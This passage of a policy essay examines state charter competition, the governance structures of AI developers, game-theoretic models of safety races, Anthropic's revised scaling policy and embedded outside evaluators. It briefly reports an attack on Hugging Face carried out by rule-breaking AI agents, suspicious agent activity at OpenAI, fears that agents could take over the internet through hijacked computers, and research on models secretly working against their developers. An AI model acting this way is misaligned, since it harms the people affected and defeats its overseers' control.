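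California has tested the doctrine's limits with a statute that applies some of the state's shareholder protections to unlisted companies incorporated elsewhere if most of their business and shareholders are in California. In 2005 the Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply that statute to a Delaware company. The question came up again over OpenAI's restructuring. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) noted that its opponents disputed both the doctrine's application and the choice between California and Delaware law.

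### Who benefits from the competition

Most large American companies have Delaware charters. William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that Delaware attracted them by leading a race to the bottom. Managers usually decide where to incorporate, so a state that wants revenue from charters has a reason to write laws that managers like. Cary thought Delaware's legislature and courts had weakened directors' duties to shareholders. He proposed federal minimum standards, under which companies could still incorporate anywhere but would gain less by choosing a lenient state.

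Ralph Winter replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that Cary had overlooked the stock market. If a state's law let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in companies chartered there. Those companies would struggle to raise money, and a buyer could acquire one cheaply and dismiss its managers. To keep their jobs, managers would therefore choose laws that investors liked, and states would supply them.

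In *Law as a Product* (1985), Roberta Romano found that share prices rose on average around the time companies reincorporated, which is hard to explain if the moves harmed shareholders. The rise is not conclusive, because companies often reincorporate as part of larger plans, such as a series of acquisitions, that could also raise the price. Romano also saw Delaware's dependence on charter revenue differently. She thought companies could trust the state to keep its law up to date because it had so much to lose if they left.

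Lucian Bebchuk argued in *Federalism and the Corporation* (1992) that whether competition between states produces good corporate law depends on what the rule covers. Suppose managers own 1% of a company worth 1,000, and a lenient law would let them take 5 for themselves while lowering the company's value by 20. They would lose 0.2 as shareholders and still be 4.8 better off. The share price would fall by only 2%, which is probably too little to provoke a takeover. Competition may therefore produce good rules on routine matters but poor ones on managers' dealings with their own company and on defences against takeovers. Bebchuk also expected competition to fail when a rule affects people who are neither managers nor shareholders.

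In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002), Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar questioned whether there was a race at all. They found that no state except Delaware was making a serious effort to attract public companies. Other states earned little from chartering them and had not built anything like Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialised court whose judges decide corporate cases without juries.

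According to Mark Roe's *Delaware's Competition* (2003), Delaware's real rival is the federal government. Congress can replace state corporate law and has already taken over parts of it. After the Enron accounting scandal, for example, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 set rules for the board committees that oversee company audits. Delaware's lawmakers therefore have to avoid provoking Congress, whatever other states do. State AI legislators also risk being overridden by Congress, but mainly for passing laws that are too strict.

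### Firm value

If Delaware's law served managers at shareholders' expense, companies incorporated there should be worth less than similar companies elsewhere. Robert Daines tested this in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001), using Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. He found that Delaware companies were worth up to 5% more from 1981 to 1996. They also received more takeover bids, which is consistent with Winter's argument.

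Guhan Subramanian found in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) that small Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies incorporated elsewhere from 1991 to 1996, but not afterwards. Larger companies, which made up 98% of his sample by size, showed no Delaware advantage in any year from 1991 to 2002. Better companies may also have been more likely to choose Delaware, which would produce a premium even if its law added no value.

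Neither study finds the serious harm to shareholders that Cary feared from Delaware's law, and Subramanian's results give little support to the claim that the law greatly benefits them. Both studies measure only a company's value to its investors, so they cannot show whether charter competition harms anyone else.

### Texas, Nevada and SB 21

In January 2024 a Delaware Court of Chancery judge cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Directors with close ties to Musk had approved it, and the company had not told shareholders about those ties before they voted. Tesla moved its charter to Texas within months of the ruling. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) describes how companies leaving Delaware, a pattern nicknamed "DExit", drew attention after the ruling. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the pay package in December 2025.

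Texas had meanwhile opened its own business court. A 2025 law, SB 29, lets companies limit derivative suits, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. A company can require plaintiffs to own a minimum share of its stock, set as high as 3%. A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026) describes the law's first major test, in which a federal court dismissed a suit against Southwest Airlines because the plaintiff owned only 100 shares. Nevada also passed a law favourable to boards. At least two states now compete with Delaware for public companies, so Kahan and Kamar's description, accurate in 2002, is out of date.

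Delaware responded in March 2025 with SB 21. Legislators introduced it a few weeks after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta was considering a move to Texas. The law protects many deals between a company and its controlling shareholder from lawsuits if either independent directors or the other shareholders approve them. A deal that takes the company private needs both approvals. SB 21 also narrows the records that shareholders can demand. Challengers argued that it unconstitutionally took power from the Court of Chancery, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it in early 2026. SB 21 appears to meet both of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions for a race, since companies were leaving and Delaware changed its law in response.

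Delaware's losses are still small. Akin's *Is It Time To DExit?*, a law firm's guide for boards, reports that 16 large public companies left from 2024 through the first half of 2025, after Delaware gained a net four in the previous two years. Delaware's share of large companies going public fell from over 80% to 77%. In 2025, 13 of the 18 companies that proposed leaving Delaware chose Nevada and two chose Texas, according to Akin's *DExit*. By mid-April 2026, more companies had chosen Texas than in all of 2025.

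Shareholder votes on these moves are poor evidence of what ordinary investors want. Dell's move to Texas won 97% approval in June 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas*), but A&O Shearman notes that Michael Dell and the investment firm Silver Lake had enough votes to pass it without other shareholders' support. Shareholders of Texas Capital Bancshares rejected a similar move in April, after the two main firms that advise investors on voting opposed it.

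The federal government also influenced the competition, as Roe's theory predicts. In September 2025 the SEC said it would allow charters that require shareholders to arbitrate disputes. Texas and Nevada permit such clauses but Delaware prohibits them, so the decision gave some managers a new reason to leave Delaware.

### Where the AI developers have their charters

| Developer | State and legal form | Who controls the board |
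|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group is a Delaware public benefit corporation; the OpenAI Foundation, which controls it, is a Delaware nonprofit | The Foundation appoints every director |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation, listed on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | A trust's share elects four of seven directors; the founders' share carries a majority of the votes for the rest |
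| xAI | Began as a Nevada benefit corporation; now part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation | Elon Musk |
| Meta | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes |
| Google | Its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through shares with extra votes |

A public benefit corporation seeks profit but also has a public purpose in its charter. Delaware created the form in 2013. Directors must balance shareholders' interests against that purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity", according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*.

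Enforcement of the public benefit corporation form is weak. A company must report on its purpose at least every two years, but the law requires no independent audit. Shareholders can sue if they own 2% of the stock or $2 million worth. At its offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, so a 2% stake would cost $22 billion and only the $2 million test matters. A person harmed by a model could not sue under this law without owning enough shares. Law professors quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think the company has wide discretion to decide what counts as a benefit.

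A company can also give up its benefit status. xAI had done so by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission.

### What the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Two states could object. California's supervision of charitable assets extends to charities with charters elsewhere. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for commitments that included these:

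- The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's.

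The rule on directors is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, which would let them weigh profit against safety. The nonprofit holds only about 26% of the company, as CalMatters reported, but it can appoint the directors through a special class of shares called Class N.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires annual public reports and sends disputes to a San Francisco court. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, such as a new mission for the company or a headquarters outside California. The promise to keep the headquarters in California is weaker than it sounds because it is subject to the nonprofit's mission and to directors' duties under Delaware law, and the notice clause provides for a possible move.

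Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called its control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Testimony in Musk's lawsuit now provides some evidence against him. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, cites this testimony but found no sign that the committee had its own staff. By September, the nonprofit had not appointed the second director who was to sit only on its board, which it was due to do by October.

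The committee's part in the events before the July attack on Hugging Face is unknown. OpenAI had noticed suspicious activity by its agents in June and resumed its cybersecurity tests in July, days before the attack. The agreement covers safety decisions of this kind.

### Promises that a new charter could weaken

Reincorporation would affect some of these commitments much more than others.

| Commitment | Where it is written | What a move to another state could change |
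|---|---|---|
| OpenAI directors consider only the mission on safety | OpenAI Group's charter and the California agreement | Another state's courts might interpret the charter clause differently, but the agreement would still bind OpenAI |
| OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release | A resolution of the nonprofit's board and a contract with the company | Little, while the contract lasts |
| Anthropic's public benefit purpose | Its charter | The purpose could disappear, or survive with weaker enforcement |
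| Anthropic's trust elects a board majority | The charter terms of a special share, Class T | A new charter could alter the share, depending on whose consent the move requires |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | The board's own arrangements | Probably nothing, because the board could normally dissolve it without moving |

OpenAI's commitments are harder to escape because it made them to a government as well as in its charter. Both parties must agree in writing to end the California agreement. The agreement does not mention reincorporation, but the nonprofit must approve any charter change, even one made through a merger, that would particularly harm its Class N shares. Delaware's attorney general is entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes, which would presumably include leaving the state. However, the nonprofit keeps control only while it holds its Class N shares,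 and its board may choose to give them up.

Anthropic was never a charity, so its promises depend more on its shareholders. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the seven founders control 50.1% of the general vote. That would normally be enough to approve a move out of Delaware, unless the charter also requires the trust's consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

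The trust's majority on the board is also less secure than four seats out of seven suggests. The trust elects three directors directly and nominates a fourth, who cannot join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee, as Boston 25 News reports. Anthropic is putting its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust can therefore be outvoted on safety if an ally of the founders holds the fourth seat. It also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

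Leaving Delaware could weaken shareholders' power to enforce the promises that remain. SpaceX requires shareholders to own 3% of its stock to bring a derivative suit, which is about $53 billion at its offering value of about $1.77 trillion. If Anthropic moved to a state that let it apply the same threshold to suits over its public benefit, the minimum holding would rise from $2 million to about $33 billion. Texas law may not allow that, but a company that could do it would be able to keep its purpose in its charter and leave almost nobody able to enforce it.

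Moving to another state can even affect suits that shareholders have already filed. After Tesla left Delaware, a judge there dismissed three suits against its directors because a bylaw adopted after the shareholders sued required such cases to go to Texas. Courts have also issued very few rulings on public benefit corporations. Most are from Delaware, and courts elsewhere need not follow them. A 2026 ruling held that such a company need not accept the highest reasonable price when it is for sale, which would help directors refuse a buyer who intended to abandon the company's safety mission.

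A company can change the purpose stated in its charter without reincorporating in another state. Anthropic's 2021 charter committed it to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", but Willison (2026) found in its Delaware filings that the company later replaced that wording. The newer purpose is arguably closer to safety, but shareholders could approve a weaker one by the same procedure.

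### Why public safety rules do not follow the charter

If OpenAI Group became a Nevada corporation, SB 53 and the EU's AI Act would still apply to it, and California's suit over its safety practices would continue. Reincorporating changes which state's law governs a company's directors and shareholders, but it has little effect on the company's duties to anyone else. Delaware's history is therefore a poor guide to whether states will compete to weaken AI safety rules.

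Winter's defence of charter competition also depends on shareholders bearing the cost of a bad rule and being able to pay less for the shares. A hospital that loses its records in an AI-enabled cyberattack has no such protection, because it never bought shares in the developer. Geradin and McCahery point out that people who suffer from spillovers have no say in the rule and receive no extra income in return. Even if charter competition served shareholders perfectly, that would not show that competition over safety rules serves the public.

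Governance promises, by contrast, do depend on where a company is chartered. Suppose a clause that makes directors delay dangerous models lowers a company's value from 1,050 to 1,000 but spares outsiders an expected harm of 200. Moving to a state where the company can drop the clause costs 1 in legal fees. Shareholders would gain 49, while the expected harm to outsiders would rise by 200. The stock market, which disciplines managers in Winter's account, would here reward them for removing a protection. Bebchuk expected competition between states to fail on rules of this kind.

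Competition could also help developers that want to make credible promises. A developer might choose a state whose courts enforce such promises, because customers, staff or regulators would then trust it more. Delaware may see a benefit in enforcing them. According to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), the agreement reinforced the state's position at the forefront of corporate governance. Romano's argument also applies, since Delaware would risk its charter revenue if its courts became unpredictable. But SB 21 suggests that Delaware gives way when controlling shareholders threaten to leave.

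Investors have so far tolerated Anthropic's unusual structure. The company sold its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, after warning buyers that its mission could hurt its financial results. Investors may value the safeguards, or they may expect them to cost little. The price will not show which explanation is right until a safety decision becomes expensive.

A government can use public law to require a safety committee that a company must keep even if it moves its charter to another state. Congress did this for audit committees in 2002, and those rules apply to listed companies whichever state issued their charters. The EU Code of Practice already requires developers that sign its safety chapter to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, and a developer would still have that duty if it moved its charter from Delaware to Texas.

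## What AI companies mean by a race to the top

A law can make a developer keep a safety practice that its shareholders would rather drop. Some AI companies have hoped that competing on safety would have a similar effect. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a practice and its rivals copy it to avoid losing reputation, staff or customers. When Anthropic announced a new version of its safety policy in February 2026, it explained the phrase as companies being "incentivized to improve, rather than weaken" their safeguards, and said it had hoped for this when it wrote the first version in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). Its chief executive used the phrase again in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that Anthropic had tried to "make safety something on which AI companies compete" (Amodei, 2026).

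In political economy, the pressure comes from a market or a government that can exclude the firm. If the soap maker in the earlier example ignored the strict market's rule, it would lose all of the 100 it earns there. A company that ignores a rival's voluntary practice loses only the customers who care about it. If those customers account for 5 of the 100, the company will copy the practice only if that costs less than 5. It can also drop the practice later without breaking any law.

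### What the mechanism needs

As with a weakly enforced law, a company gains more from following a rival's practice than from merely claiming to follow it if

o × v > k

where v is what the company would lose if outsiders found that its claim was false, o is the chance that they would find out, and k is the cost of the practice, including any delay. Suppose v is 10. Publishing a safety framework might cost 1, and everybody can see whether a company has done it, so the company publishes. Strict controls on how staff use an unreleased model might cost 3, with a one-in-ten chance that outsiders would notice their absence. The company then does better to promise the controls and skip them. Pausing for three months might cost 50, which is more than v, so the company would not pause even if everybody were watching.

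A practice therefore has to be visible, and many, such as controls on internal deployment, are not.

Someone whose choice matters to the company also has to value the practice. Customers can't be relied on to do so. A business that buys a coding assistant cares whether it leaks data, but most victims of a biological attack would never have bought anything from the developer. Investors may care more. An analyst quoted in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* wrote, before Anthropic sold shares to the public, that "safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for".

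Employees have the most power, because developers compete for them and California lets them join a rival at once. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Such senior staff would have had less reason to turn to the government if they thought staff pressure was enough.

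A company must also have little to gain by abandoning the practice. For some practices, that gain grows as more rivals adopt them. If four of five developers pause, the fifth can win customers from all of them. A company gains nothing comparable by being the only one without a published safety framework.

Experts outside the companies also worry about competition. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. Competition among developers or states tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. These figures are the experts' opinions, not observed rates of harm.

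### A model in which rivals cut safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which competition lowers safety. It works as follows:

1. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, which chance determines.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus s.
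3. The team with the highest score wins. Its s is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.
4. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures hostility. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by d. The leader can then afford a safety level of

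s = d / e

or 1, if d is larger than e. With more safety than this, the second team would cut its own safety and overtake. The table shows the second team's choice when the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5.

| Leader's safety | Second team's payoff if it stays behind | Most it can get by overtaking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.1 | The leader wins with safety of 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | The leader just keeps its lead, with safety of 0.4 |
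| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | The second team wins with safety just under 0.4 |

In the last row, the leader tried to be more careful than its lead allowed, and the winner was slightly less safe than if the leader had settled for a safety level of 0.4. Even at that level, there is a 60% chance of disaster.

Greater hostility between teams (e) lowers safety (s). With the same lead of 0.2, s would be 1 if e were 0.2, but only 0.2 if e were 1. Adding teams usually lowers safety too, because the best two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At an e of 0.5, those leads give safety levels of about 0.67 and 0.33. An extra team can help slightly if each team knows only its own capability and barely minds losing, because a larger field tends to produce a stronger winner, which can take more care.

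Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that information can increase the danger. Take two teams with an e of 1. If neither knows any capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If each knows both capabilities, the winner's safety level averages a third, because a team that sees the race is close cuts safety further. This is a problem for a race to the top, which needs companies to show their safeguards, because the evidence that a safeguard is adequate may also reveal how capable the model is.

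The model leaves out the rewards that Anthropic was counting on. If we add them by assuming that customers and staff make up for half of the speed a team loses to safety, the leader's 0.2 lead supports a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. If they made up for all of it, every team would choose full safety. Whether companies race to the top or the bottom therefore depends on how much of the lost speed these rewards make up for. The rewards also have to go to teams that are careful, not to teams that only claim to be.

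### When regulating the race helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) asked in *To Regulate or Not* when a government should intervene in such a race. In their model, developers choose between safe and unsafe development, and they tend to imitate whichever choice has brought larger gains. Unsafe developers work *f* times as fast but risk an accident that wipes out their gains.

When the race is short and the prize large, regulation improves the outcome if the risk of an accident is between 1 − 1/f and 1 − 1/(3f), or about 33% to 78% when f is 1.5. In that range, society would prefer safety but unsafe developers win. Below it, society does better with fast development, and enforcing safety would waste benefits. Above it, unsafe developers lose so often that safe ones prevail without help. Han and colleagues found that when the race is long, a government may sometimes do better to encourage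 risk-taking.

In the basic version of the model, the developer that cuts corners suffers the accident. Because the worst harms from AI would fall mostly on other people, there would be a case for regulation at a much lower level of risk. Nobody has good estimates of the risk or f for frontier AI, so the model is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for deciding whether to regulate.

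### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

In its February 2026 review, Anthropic judged that part of this plan had worked. The policy had pushed it to build better filters to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it had activated these filters in May 2025 at reasonable cost. Some other companies had added similar filters, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of the original policy. This is Anthropic's account of its own influence, and other causes are possible. For example, DeepMind published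 its framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's but only days before governments gathered companies in Seoul to sign safety commitments.

Other parts had failed. Anthropic found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial of whether they would help someone in practice gave ambiguous results. Governments had acted slowly. One company might also be unable to achieve the next levels of protection on its own. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

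Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justified this as a collective action problem, in effect a prisoner's dilemma among developers. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It now lists separately what it plans to do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and an appendix ties some of its conduct to its rivals':

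| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | That no rival will soon build such a model |
| Every competitor at that level has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can | How well all of those rivals control their risks |
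| One competitor has a much better safeguard | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay | That the safeguard works, and that copying it would cost no more than it cost the rival |

The first promise resembles the leader's choice in the race model, since Anthropic would use its lead to improve safety and stop doing so when the lead ran out. The third is a race to the top as Anthropic uses the phrase. It applies only to safeguards that are supported by strong evidence and cost Anthropic no more than they cost the rival. These limits are close to the conditions above.

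The race model also supports Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge, since a leader that is too careful loses to a less careful rival. But if every developer reasons this way, nobody pauses, as in Abiri's dilemma between two countries. The promises also depend on facts about rivals' unreleased models, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The company also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead.

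The change shows that Anthropic, the company most committed to the idea of a race to the top, expected others to copy its less demanding practices but not its most demanding one. It does not clearly prove that competition broke the pledge, because Anthropic also gave reasons that would apply without rivals, such as the ambiguous tests. The appendix was still in the policy's contents in version 3.4, from July 2026.

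### The September pledges and what followed

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, that companies had to slow the improvement of AI models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it increasingly helped to build its successors. His second was the July attack on Hugging Face, because a more capable group of agents that was equally willing to break rules could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

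Amodei proposed three steps. Frontier companies would first give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" to check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the companies train models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step and asked governments to make other companies match it. Amodei noted that some coordination between companies would need government support because it was legally difficult.

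Rivals responded within hours. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk also agreed, TheWrap reported, but Musk's reply, "Dario is right", contained no commitment. He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. President Trump dismissed the concern.

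On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work inside the company. METR's terms were better than the negotiations had suggested. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic gave its other evaluators less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed approval to publish.

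OpenAI followed on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's pledge, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research would study whether models secretly work against their developers. METR would examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce would spend six weeks checking OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire would analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

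The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as CNA reported them, with Apollo's terms at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
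| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with employees it has not approved in advance |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Information from staff | METR had asked for private interviews | Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

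Several researchers thought OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that they did not have employee-level access.

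A rival's example clearly prompted Altman's promise, which came 17 days before the White House accord. The reasons for what OpenAI delivered are harder to identify. OpenAI linked the assessments to the accord, in which it had agreed to independent assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded that political pressure had forced it to act, though OpenAI did not admit that. But after the July attack, with California's attorney general demanding documents, it had reasons to open up regardless of what Anthropic did.

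Outside evaluators could also make a race to the top work better, because they can see practices that the public cannot. The first published results came on 5 November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate, and the race model predicts this difficulty. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, although they can see where it relied on hidden evidence.

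Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But those supervisors answer to a regulator, and a bank cannot choose them or decline to renew their contract, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. Goodfire's independence is especially doubtful because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire is said to have refused.

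The pledges so far cover the part of Amodei's plan that requires the least sacrifice from companies. A company that slowed development would lose customers and perhaps its lead, whereas letting six evaluators into its office would not delay its work. Amodei did not offer to have Anthropic slow down alone, which is consistent with the policy it had adopted in February.

### Whether voluntary practice led to law or delayed it

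Defenders of the voluntary approach argue that legislators built on it. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic says its policy was meant to encourage such transparency rules. The laws do require the kind of framework that the companies invented, and legislators could demand it more easily because several developers had already shown it to be practical. Anthropic also supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

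Critics reply that voluntary promises helped postpone legislation by letting companies argue that it was unnecessary. The dates are consistent with this, since California's SB 53 took effect more than two years after Anthropic published its policy. OpenAI and Google both had frameworks when they lobbied against the bill. Abiri similarly accuses companies of using talk of a race with China to avoid oversight. But nobody can show that legislators would have acted sooner without the frameworks, and the federal government's hostility to AI rules since 2025 more simply explains why there is no national law.

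The critics have a stronger case about the content of the laws. Companies wrote the first drafts, so legislators began with the duties companies had been willing to accept. Because the promise to pause never became law, Anthropic could drop it in February 2026 by publishing a new version of its policy.

Anthropic no longer argues that setting an example is enough. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing by outside experts and for a government agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In September he also asked governments to require embedded evaluators. Governments that do so will probably start from the agreements METR and Apollo have negotiated. If a law copied those agreements unchanged, developers could still choose their evaluators and redact the evidence.
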